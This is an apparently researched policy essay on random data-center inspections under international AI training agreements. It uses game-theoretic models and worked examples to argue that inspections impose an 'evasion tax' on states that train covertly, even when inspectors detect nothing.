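# Random inspections as a tax on covert AI training

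## Covert AI training and the inspections proposed against it

An international agreement to limit AI training would be of little use to a government that could not check whether the other parties were complying. One proposed check is the random inspection of data centers, which house the computers used for training, on dates that the inspected party cannot predict. Inspectors would look for covert training runs, in which a party secretly trains an AI model in violation of the agreement.

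The usual argument for random inspections is that they might catch a violation, or that fear of discovery might prevent one. The most likely result, though, is that inspectors visit for years and find nothing, either because nobody cheated or because somebody cheated undetected. Even an undetected cheater may have had to pause, hide or move the training run because of the inspectors, all of which take time and money. How much depends on what a training run involves and on what inspectors are allowed to see.

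### Training runs, chips and checkpoints

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the process that sets those numbers. The computers feed the model a batch of examples, measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones, calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error, adjust the parameters slightly, and start on the next batch. For a large model this takes weeks or months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty whose definition of training also includes later stages, such as fine-tuning a finished model or reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

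"Compute" means both the calculations that a training run needs and the chips that perform them. Computing power is commonly measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second. An H100-equivalent is that amount of computing power on any chip. A run of 10^26 operations, a realistic size for a leading model in 2026, would take a single H100 about 3,200 years at full speed, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands of chips.

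After each batch, those chips have to pool their corrections so that they all continue from the same parameters. This produces heavy network traffic, which short, fast cables inside one data center carry easily. Several data centers can also share a run, though with more difficulty. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind both papers, has since studied how far such distributed training can go.

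During a run, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume. They would need checkpoints even without inspections, because something often breaks when a run uses so many chips. After an interruption, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since. Stopping a run therefore adds expense and delay but is rarely a disaster, which limits the damage an inspection can do by interrupting a covert run.

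Inspection is conceivable because training a frontier model takes so much hardware. The finished model fits on a few disks, but the chips that trained it fill a building. At up to 700 watts each, 30,000 H100s draw up to 21 megawatts, not counting cooling. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, gives frontier AI's dependence on compute as its first argument for checking compute.

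### Kinds of inspection

Proposals differ in who picks the site and in how much warning its operator gets.

| Inspection | Why the inspectors come | What the operator knows beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled | A routine fixed in the agreement | The date, long in advance |
| Random | A draw that selects the site or the date | That visits happen, but not when |
| Short-notice | Routine, draw or suspicion | The date, but only hours or a few days ahead |
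| Challenge | Another party suspects this particular site | Nothing until the other party's request |

A random inspection can still come with long notice. The notice period is the time between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' access, so a visit on a random date with a two-week notice period gives the site two weeks' warning. Geography also limits how short the notice period can be. The MIRI draft suggests, as one possible standard, that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

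*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates periodic and surprise visits as deployable now and as the method with the strongest precedent in existing treaties. According to the survey, however, visits take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. The survey also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware, and monitoring designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues do not think that level is feasible yet.

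A random draw also requires a list of sites, which can include declared sites, meaning those that a party has reported to the others, but not unreported ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into showing that the declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared work could go on inside a known data center or inside one that nobody has reported. Random inspections work well enough for known data centers. For an unreported one, somebody must first become suspicious and then use a challenge inspection.

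Somebody has to go inside a data center to check for covert training, because grounds for suspicion can be hard to find from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement methods, cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount. Other large users of electricity look much the same to a power company. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Internet traffic doesn't reveal a training run either, because the chips exchange their corrections over the building's internal network.

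### What an inspector could check

The inspectors' simplest job is to check whether the number of chips in the racks, and their serial numbers, match what the operator reported. Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen between visits.

Counting chips can be difficult, as a recent smuggling case suggests. In 2026, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro were indicted for allegedly conspiring to send chips to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a set of proposals for policing American export rules, discusses the case and proposes that inspectors check the credentials of the people present against a list submitted in advance, look for tampered serial-number stickers, and test that the equipment works.

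A correct count shows that the chips are present, but not what they have been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for checking their use, called compute accounting. The operator logs every job, and inspectors verify the log, partly by re-running a sample of the jobs on a computer that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The 97-day run worked out below would use about 70 million chip-hours. That is 30% of the capacity of a 100,000-chip site over the period, so even a fairly rough account should reveal a gap that large if the operator has not falsified the log. The difficult part is establishing that the log has not been falsified, and a trusted computer for re-running jobs does not exist yet.

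Inspectors could also measure power use, heat and network traffic, or ask for the training code, data and checkpoints of a declared run. The MIRI draft provides for all of these.

### The main proposals

The MIRI agreement is the most detailed of the proposals and by far the strictest. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which its drafters expect would lead to human extinction. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility. Each party must register its clusters within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days.

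The drafters chose 16 because a cluster that small would need two years to reach the ban's threshold, even under favorable assumptions. They acknowledge that the figure would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that finding a data center with 100,000 chips is easy and that finding one with 10,000 is probably manageable. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

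At declared sites, the draft provides for continuous on-site verification, which goes well beyond random visits. If the agreement's technical body judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance against prohibited work, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved checks then confirm that they stay off. Challenge inspections cover everything else. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

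A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so the text as written would let either country block an inspection on its own soil. The draft also lets both countries run independent verification efforts, built on their intelligence services. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because intelligence services cannot demand entry to a building.

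Baker and colleagues start from a different place. They want a system that could verify many possible rules, from compute limits to mandatory safety tests, for work that uses thousands of chips over several months, and they want it to do so without exposing anyone's secrets. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

- security features built into the chips
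- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that record such things as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The six layers do not include visiting inspectors, though someone would have to install the taps and sensors and make sure they kept reporting accurately. According to the paper, a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. The three that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

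*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of the proposals. The Safe AI Forum published it on November 24, and both Chinese and Western researchers contributed to it. It is more a basis for talks than a draft treaty. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries, discusses how to turn a broad goal into a specific claim that the other side can check, and sorts verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Shih, Song and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both governments accept will take further research and testing.

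As of early December 2026, no international inspection of AI training is in force. The closest US equivalent is a voluntary national accord between President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies, which includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The American and Chinese governments are due to hold talks on AI safety following their summit in May, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome while Washington had issued no matching statement. The roadmap lists access and verification among the likely difficulties.

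If a treaty came soon, verification would probably have to rely heavily on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the technical methods need years of development, and that physical access can often substitute for them. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reaches a similar view in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Because the technical tools are not ready, the review argues, governments that agreed on a pause now would probably have to close data centers and rely on inspectors, satellites and similar means.

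### A reference run

Putting numbers on the costs of evasion requires a concrete example. The reference run is a covert training run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization, where utilization means the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training work. Its length follows directly:

30,000 chips × 990 trillion operations a second × 0.40 ≈ 1.19 × 10^19 operations a second

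10^26 ÷ (1.19 × 10^19) ≈ 8.4 million seconds ≈ 97 days

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 per chip. At that price, the hardware for the reference run costs about $940 million, excluding the building and electricity. Prices have changed since, so this figure is reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

A training run of 10^26 operations is, if anything, on the large side. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stated on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has clarified that the count includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. backslashN took this as bad news for any agreement that depends on verifying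 compute, since a dangerous run might be smaller than drafters had assumed. A reply pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covered only "most" models.

The worry is fair, because the same 30,000 chips would finish a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in 29 days, leaving inspectors less than a third of the time they would have during the reference run. Faster arithmetic would also shorten the window. The full reference run would take about 39 days if the chips used 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, as Scher and colleagues assume in their own estimates. The MIRI limit of 10^24 operations is far lower than either run. The reference chips would pass it in just under 24 hours, and 300 chips would reach it in 97 days. The reference run therefore represents an attempt to match the leading developers, and is far larger than the smallest violation an agreement might need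 to catch.

Inspections could affect a covert training run in two ways. Their detection value comes from finding violations or making states fear being caught. The evasion tax is the time, money and effort that a cheater spends to avoid discovery, whether or not anyone detects the run.

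## The standard view that inspections work by detecting violations

Most writing on AI verification treats inspections as useful only for detecting violations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, define verification as the ability to detect non-compliance. They write that an ideal method would very probably reveal a violation before the violator gained any meaningful advantage. They include data center inspections among ten possible methods, but think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to find an unauthorized training run.

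Other work on AI agreements also focuses on detection. *How to Catch a GPU* stops at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violator. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs, and asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

Governments have bargained over inspections in similar terms. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have had to settle doubtful cases because seismographs could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The talks did not produce a full ban, and that year's treaty left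 out underground tests.

Inspectors can detect a violation either by finding a covert training run or by being refused entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or make it a violation in its own right. To avoid detection, a cheating state therefore has to let the inspectors in and make sure they find nothing.

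### How much detection is enough

Inspectors can miss many violations and still deter cheating, as long as the risk of being caught makes cheating less attractive than complying. Lippitz and Strait, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked out when this holds in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989). "Suspect-site inspection" is the older name for a challenge inspection. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on long-range nuclear weapons, and had agreed in 1987 to short-notice inspections of sites that either side suspected.

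In their model, a state chooses whether to comply or cheat. The other side looks at its evidence and either responds or does nothing. Each of the four outcomes has a value to the inspected state:

| | The other side does nothing | The other side responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state cheats | Undetected evasion: V4 = 1 | Challenged evasion: V2 |
| The state complies | Accepted compliance: V3 | False accusation: V1 = 0 |

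Only the relative values matter, so Lippitz and Strait set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. They assume accepted compliance is worth more than challenged evasion, so V3 is greater than V2.

The model also needs two probabilities. The chance that the other side detects cheating is x, and the chance that it correctly recognizes compliance is y. Detection here includes the response, because evidence that nobody acts on is of little concern to a cheater. The state compares two averages:

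Value of complying = yV3 + (1 − y) × 0 = yV3

Value of cheating = xV2 + (1 − x) × 1

It complies when the value of complying is higher, which rearranges to:

x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1

Suppose the state values challenged evasion at 0.2 and accepted compliance at 0.7, and the other side recognizes compliance 95% of the time. Then yV3 is 0.665, so the state complies only if 0.8x exceeds 0.335, which means x must exceed about 0.42. It would comply if it put the chance of detection at 45%, even though it would probably get away with cheating.

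The values are only illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Change to the example | Detection must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 42% |
| More false accusations (y = 0.8) | 55% |
| Compliance is worth less (V3 = 0.5) | 66% |
| The response to cheating is milder (V2 = 0.5) | 67% |

If V2 is higher than yV3, even certain detection is not enough, because the state would rather cheat and face the response.

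False accusations matter because a state that expects to be accused whether or not it complies has less reason to comply. An inspecting government that responds to every faint signal raises x but lowers y. Visits can ease this trade-off by clearing an honest state whose site looked suspicious from outside. But Lippitz and Strait point out that visits can also lower x. Governments that might have responded to strong satellite evidence alone may instead wait for inspectors to confirm it, and a cheater that hides the evidence in time can discredit a correct accusation.

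### Why both sides randomize

The inequality gives the detection probability needed for deterrence, but not the best way to use a limited number of visits. The branch of game theory that studies this problem is called inspection games. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces it to arms control studies in the 1960s.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the basic game with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and the checks would waste money. If they never checked, nobody would pay. Each side can exploit any fixed choice the other makes, so the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The inspectors should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, for example, a 5% chance of a check makes riding without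 a ticket cost as much on average as paying.

An arms inspector has a harder problem, because the number of visits is limited and the inspected state can count them. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied this case at the RAND Corporation, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, later generalized it. The smallest version has two months, one visit and a state that wants to cheat once. If the state cheats and gets away with it, the inspector loses 1 point and the state gains 1. If the inspector catches it, the payoffs are reversed. The inspector's payoffs are:

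| | The state cheats in month one | The state waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inspector visits in month one | +1: the inspector catches the state | −1: no visits remain, so the state cheats in month two |
| The inspector waits | −1: the state gets away with it | 0: a visit in month two is certain, so the state complies |

An inspector who always came in the same month would never catch anyone, because the state would cheat in the other month. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector visits in month one with probability 1/3, and the state cheats in month one with probability 1/3. Multiplying out the four cases shows that the state cheats at some point in 5 out of 9 games, and the inspector catches it in 1 out of 9.

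That is poor protection, but the penalty for a caught violation was no larger than the reward for a successful one. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the state cheats in only 17% of games, and the inspector catches it in fewer than 1% of games. Inspectors who almost never catch anyone may therefore still deter a lot of cheating.

Von Stengel also considers an inspector who can commit to a random schedule and announce it. The state then does best to comply as long as any visits remain. A treaty could provide that kind of commitment by fixing how often inspectors come while keeping the dates secret.

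### Detecting a violation in time

An inspector who discovers a covert training run after it has finished may be too late. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is a set amount, roughly what a first bomb would require, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

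What counts as timely depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these estimates:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these materials | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
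| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s describes how the agency turned such estimates into targets. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, it aimed to detect a diversion within two to three weeks. Its sampling of materials was meant to give a 90–95% chance of detection and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. A full inventory required a plant to stop production and often took longer than a week, so inspectors could not do one every two weeks. They relied on cameras, seals and partial counts in between.

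*Inspection Games over Time*, a 2020 monograph by Avenhaus and Krieger, distinguishes two ways to model timeliness. In some models, each additional day before discovery adds to the inspector's loss. In others, all that matters is whether discovery comes before a deadline.

For the reference run, the deadline would be at most 97 days after the start, minus the time other governments need to respond. An annual inspection on a fixed date would be useless against such a run, since a cheater could fit three of them between visits.

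The deadline for AI may also get shorter. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Each has to detect a secret advance by the other early enough to respond by restarting its own program. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause in Gan's example, so a cheater needs less and less time. The follower would take 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, and less than six months if it cheated two years later. Deterrence therefore requires more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months. An inspection schedule that is fast enough in the first year of an AI agreement could well be too slow in the third,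 though the specific dates mean little because Gan's inputs are assumptions rather than estimates.

Nuclear safeguards also show how the standard view interprets an inspection that finds nothing. In 1982, according to the booklet, the IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. It had found no diversions in twenty years, and regarded this as evidence that states were complying. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely inspectors were to find a diversion if one had occurred. In the 1990s, the agency had to strengthen its system after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states that had accepted safeguards on all their material. The material and activities were at undeclared locations, which routine inspectors did not visit.

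### If the cheater can always hide in time

Von Stengel's game assumes that an inspector who visits during a violation always notices it, but Munich's ticket inspectors missed some fare dodgers. In 1997, the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

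A state hiding a covert training run would try to do the same. The detection probability x then depends on how often inspectors come and on how likely each visit is to reveal the run. If visits fall on random days, independently of one another, then for the reference run:

x = 1 − e^(−0.266 × visits per year × chance that a visit reveals the run)

The factor 0.266 is the run's length in years. To reach the 42% detection probability from the earlier example, inspectors would have to visit the site this often:

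| Chance that a visit reveals the run | Visits needed per year |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 204 |

Even these figures may be too optimistic for the lower rows, because they are based on the assumption that each visit has an independent chance of catching the cheater. A hiding method that fools the inspectors once will probably fool them again, in which case more visits add little chance of detection.

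If the cheater can always hide in time, x is zero and the Lippitz-Strait condition becomes yV3 > 1, which is impossible because y cannot exceed 1 and V3 is less than 1. The value of challenged evasion, V2, no longer appears in the condition, so a harsher punishment would not help either. Lippitz and Strait took this possibility seriously, reporting in their introduction a belief that the Soviet Union would use any means available to stop an inspection from ever detecting evasion. On the standard view, inspections that never detect evasion seem worthless as a deterrent, however often they take place.

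The conclusion follows only if undetected evasion keeps its full value. Setting V4 at 1 is fine for comparing outcomes under one set of inspection rules, but leaving it at 1 after adding inspections assumes that hiding from the inspectors doesn't reduce the cheater's gain. The two-month game makes the same assumption, since a successful violation earns the state 1 point no matter how hard it was to avoid the visit. The IAEA's conversion times do too. They assume that the state has all the necessary facilities and has already tested its processes, and they allow no extra time for hiding the work.

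Under the assumption, a cheater who expects that inspectors could come on any day still finishes the reference run in 97 days, with the same 30,000 chips and at the same cost as without inspections. Lippitz and Strait drop the assumption later in their paper, where they let the cost of hiding reduce the value of evasion.

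## The argument that inspections raise the cost of evasion

To bring the cost of hiding into their model, Lippitz and Strait treat a state considering illegal weapons much like a company deciding how much to produce. Each weapon adds value, but less than the one before, because the state assigns the first weapons to its most important military missions. Lippitz and Strait express this value in money so that they can compare it with costs. They assume that the rival state is keeping to the treaty, since a weapon's value depends on what the rival has.

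The total cost of a state's weapons jumps each time it needs a new factory. Between jumps, it rises by the cost of making and deploying each weapon. The state does best at the number of weapons where value exceeds cost by the most. If the treaty limit is below that number, the state has a reason to cheat. The value of accepted compliance, V3, is value minus cost at the treaty limit. The value of undetected evasion, V4, is value minus cost at the state's best number.

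Hiding makes every weapon above the limit more expensive. The state must spend a fixed amount to hide anything at all, so the cost line jumps at the limit. It must also spend more on each weapon, so the line rises more steeply from there. Lippitz and Strait draw one such line for hiding from satellites and other intelligence, and a higher, steeper one for hiding from inspectors as well. With each new line, the widest gap between the weapons' value and their cost shrinks and moves closer to the limit, so the state gains less from cheating and fewer illegal weapons are worth building.

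Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose that n weapons are worth 20√n, that a legal weapon costs 0.5, and that the treaty allows 100. A compliant state then has a net value of 200 − 50 = 150. Leaving out fixed costs, a cheating state would choose as follows:

| Cost of each weapon above the limit | Best number of weapons | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (no hiding) | 400 | 200 |
| 0.625 (hiding from satellites) | 256 | 172.5 |
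| 0.8 (hiding from inspectors too) | 156 | 155 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 150 |

Between the second and third rows, the number of illegal weapons falls from 156 to 56 because of inspections, even if inspectors never find one. The remaining gain from cheating is only 5, so a fixed cost above 5 would make full compliance the better choice. Lippitz and Strait say that the cost of hiding may remove the incentive to cheat altogether, or may only make some of the illegal weapons not worth building, which they still count as a deterrent effect.

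A state can build missiles one at a time, whereas a covert training run produces a single model. If a somewhat smaller run gives a somewhat weaker model, a cheater may respond to higher costs by training on a smaller scale, just as it might build fewer missiles. But if most of the value lies beyond some threshold of capability, a smaller run is nearly worthless, and the cheater will still attempt the full run until costs rise enough that it gives up entirely.

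### The adjusted example

In the earlier example, complying was worth 0.665 to the state, undetected evasion (V4) 1 and challenged evasion (V2) 0.2, so it complied only if the chance of detection exceeded about 42%. Now suppose that hiding from inspectors costs the state 0.15, whether or not anyone catches it. V4 falls to 0.85 and V2 to 0.05:

Value of complying = 0.665, as before

Value of cheating = 0.05x + 0.85(1 − x) = 0.85 − 0.8x

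The state now complies if x exceeds 0.185 ÷ 0.8, or about 23%. If each visit had a 10% chance of revealing the reference run, inspectors would need about 10 visits a year instead of 20, assuming that hiding from 10 visits costs as much as hiding from 20.

Higher costs lower the threshold further, until it reaches zero at a cost of 0.335. The state then complies even if it is certain it could hide in time. Inspections that never detect anything can therefore deter cheating, as long as the cost of hiding from them is high enough.

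The 0.15 is arbitrary, like the other values in the example. Lippitz and Strait doubt that anyone could precisely locate the boundary between complying and cheating, given how uncertain and changeable governments are. They would judge inspections by the more modest test of whether they make compliance more likely.

### Six premises

Applied to AI training, the argument has six premises:

1. A cheater that fears a visit changes its behavior.
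2. The change costs time, money or skilled labor.
3. Cheaters pay this cost even if nobody ever catches them.
4. They cannot avoid it cheaply.
5. Parties that comply with the agreement pay much less.
6. Slower or smaller cheating is better for the other parties than cheating at full speed and scale.

Premises 1 to 4 are about whether the evasion tax exists, and premises 5 and 6 are about whether it is worth imposing. People could reasonably dispute any of them.

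A cheater has no reason to change its behavior if it thinks inspectors wouldn't recognize a covert training run, for example because they only count chips.

Even a cheater that does react may lose little time. If it can resume from a checkpoint, pausing for three days would lengthen the 97-day reference run by only 3%.

Whether inspections burden successful cheaters depends on when the burdens arise. Some arise only when inspectors come, and a lucky cheater might finish its training run between visits. Inspections would then have burdened it only with the preparations it had already made.

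A rich state might also accept the cost. Scher and Thiergart assume that states may spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on evading verification. The chips for the reference run cost about $940 million, so such a state could pay for them twice without much strain. Scher and Thiergart also warn against judging what states can do by what AI companies do now. A government may be able to afford a method that a company avoids because it costs more. One-time costs particularly weaken the argument, because a state that has already paid them may have to pay little more when inspections become more frequent.

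Inspections also impose costs on honest parties, so the argument depends on how much more they cost cheaters. If inspections lower the value of both cheating and complying by 0.15, the required chance of detection goes back up to 42%. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly regulate AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, write that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. On $940 million of chips, that would be roughly $1–9 million. But the estimate is for verification hardware, and visits that interrupt a developer's work could cost much more.

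The value of slowing a cheater down depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by a co-author of the plan, argues that the length of a slowdown is an imperfect measure of its value. It gives a 95% chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown, but only 50% after an equally long one that relies on harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research. Those guesses are about slowdowns that countries agree on, but the point also applies to delaying a cheater. If a covert training run takes three months longer and no other government does anything useful in those months, the delay has achieved little.

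Still, small delays could be valuable if an agreement depends on having time to respond. In Gan's model, the agreement is limited to 19 months because the leading country would then have less than 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance. If Gan's assumptions are right and evading inspections added one month to any secret advance, the agreement would last about four months longer, until about month 23 (interpolating between Gan's figures).

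A smaller covert project can also be much slower. The reference run would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of 30,000. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the scenario, the plan's creators expect the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. They calculate that a covert project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Even cheating this slow carries some risk. *Five counterintuitive insights*, written by one co-author, puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or gets far enough to force the other parties to act, at about 20%.

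### How the tax differs from a fine, deterrence and denial

The evasion tax consists of the money a cheater spends on its own precautions, or the training time it loses. Nobody collects this tax, but the word fits because the burden falls on an activity whenever it takes place, whereas a fine requires somebody to catch the offender.

In the Lippitz-Strait model, a fine lowers only V2, the payoff from cheating and being caught, while an evasion tax also lowers V4, the payoff from cheating undetected. Suppose the other side increases its punishment by 0.15 and hiding doesn't reduce the cheater's payoff. V2 falls to 0.05, V4 stays at 1, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 42% to 35%. An evasion tax of 0.15 would instead lower it to 23%, because the tax applies even to cheaters who aren't caught. The difference is greatest for a cheater that is sure it can hide, since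 it can ignore any fine.

Deterrence is a broader idea than the evasion tax. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a critique of a proposal that states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. The prospect of paying the evasion tax can deter a state in this sense, as the prospect of punishment can. But only states that go ahead with covert training pay the tax, so if it is high enough to deter every state, none pays it.

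Denial means physically preventing or slowing a training run, for example by cutting off the supply of chips. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) discusses denial separately from inspection. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to internal messages, code and computing records, so that an unapproved training run would be very hard to hide. It adds that if a country refused to admit inspectors, others could still slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs.

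Such measures slow a program from outside, so the state cannot escape them by being less careful. An evasion tax comes from the cheater's own precautions, which it can drop at any time if it accepts a higher risk of discovery.

Every state that hosts inspectors, whether it complies or cheats, has to escort them, answer their questions and put up with some disruption. The evasion tax is only what a cheating state spends beyond that. The shared burden does not affect the choice between complying and cheating, because it makes both less attractive by the same amount, but it can make governments less willing to sign the agreement.

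Three imaginary states show how these effects differ. Each plans to carry out the reference run in secret:

- The first takes no precautions and trains at full speed. Inspectors discover the run on day 40, and other governments respond with sanctions.
- The second takes precautions against inspectors. It finishes after 150 days instead of 97 and spends an extra $200 million, and nobody finds out.
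- The third works out the likely costs and risks, and gives up before it starts.

| State | Evasion tax paid | What inspections achieved | What inspectors report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trains at full speed | None | Detection on day 40 | A violation |
| Trains slowly | 53 days and $200 million | A delay | Nothing found |
| Gives up | None | Deterrence | Nothing found |

Punishing the state that trained at full speed works like a fine. It would become denial only if somebody then shut down the state's data center. Inspections affected the other two states just as much, but the inspectors' reports on them would look the same as reports on a state that had never considered cheating. Measuring the size of the evasion tax would therefore take evidence from inside a covert program, rather than a count of violations.

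Giving up could be the most common response. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that an agreement criminalizing frontier AI research would cut total effort on it to about 1–10% of its previous level. Scher calls the figure speculative and expects it to depend on how credible enforcement is. Deterrence would account for most of that fall, as researchers and investors left the field. The evasion tax would add to this, because anyone who continued in secret would work more slowly or at greater expense.

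### Cost reasoning in proposals for AI agreements

Writers on AI agreements sometimes discuss the cost of evasion, though usually in passing. The clearest case is Scher and Thiergart, who think verification and enforcement mechanisms should aim to make violations several orders of magnitude more costly, because the likely violators are rich states. For example, the mechanisms could make a prohibited training run take over 100 times longer, in which case the reference run would take almost 27 years.

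Scher and Thiergart add that weaker measures could still be useful, especially in combination. If the effects multiply, two measures that each make a run ten times longer would together meet the standard, as would seven that each double its length. The same measures would fall far short if their effects only added. Scher and Thiergart do not apply the standard to random inspections or estimate how much delay visits would cause. A 2026 post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, also judges verification measures by how much they would slow training.

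*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early example of the more common focus on detection. It proposes that AI chips keep records of the models they train and that inspectors examine a sample of the chips. The paper calculates how large the sample must be to catch a large training run with a chosen probability, such as 90%, within 30 days of its end. The calculation does not include what the cheater spends on avoiding the sample.

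*How to Catch a GPU* looks for each policy's "enforcement breaking point", the size of violation below which the policy stops working. Measuring how much a policy raises the cost of evasion would give a more gradual answer. A policy that cannot find small covert projects may still make them slower or more expensive. If a policy finds nearly all large projects, that may be partly because it forces cheaters to stay small.

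Baker and colleagues come close to including the cost of evasion but set it aside. In a footnote, they assume that a cheater will choose whichever part of a verification system is least likely to catch it, so the whole system detects cheating only about as well as its weakest part. They note that this might not hold if cheating in one part were especially costly.

The exception could matter a great deal. Suppose that the state from the earlier example can cheat in two ways. One carries a 10% risk of detection but costs 0.3 in precautions, and the other carries a 30% risk but costs only 0.05. Its options are worth:

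| Option | Ignoring the cost of precautions | Including it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheat with a 10% risk | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Cheat with a 30% risk | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Comply | 0.665 | 0.665 |

If precautions were free, the state would choose the safer way to cheat, and the other side would have a 10% chance of catching it. When the state has to pay for precautions, it does better to cheat in the riskier way and accept a 30% chance of getting caught. The state still cheats, but the cost of precautions triples its chance of getting caught.

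## Why the cost depends on a credible threat of detection

Suppose a state secretly carries out the reference run at a declared data center. Inspectors arrive unannounced on random days, but they can only count chips. The state has declared every chip, so the count always matches the declaration. The inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are training a banned model or doing permitted work, and the state knows this.

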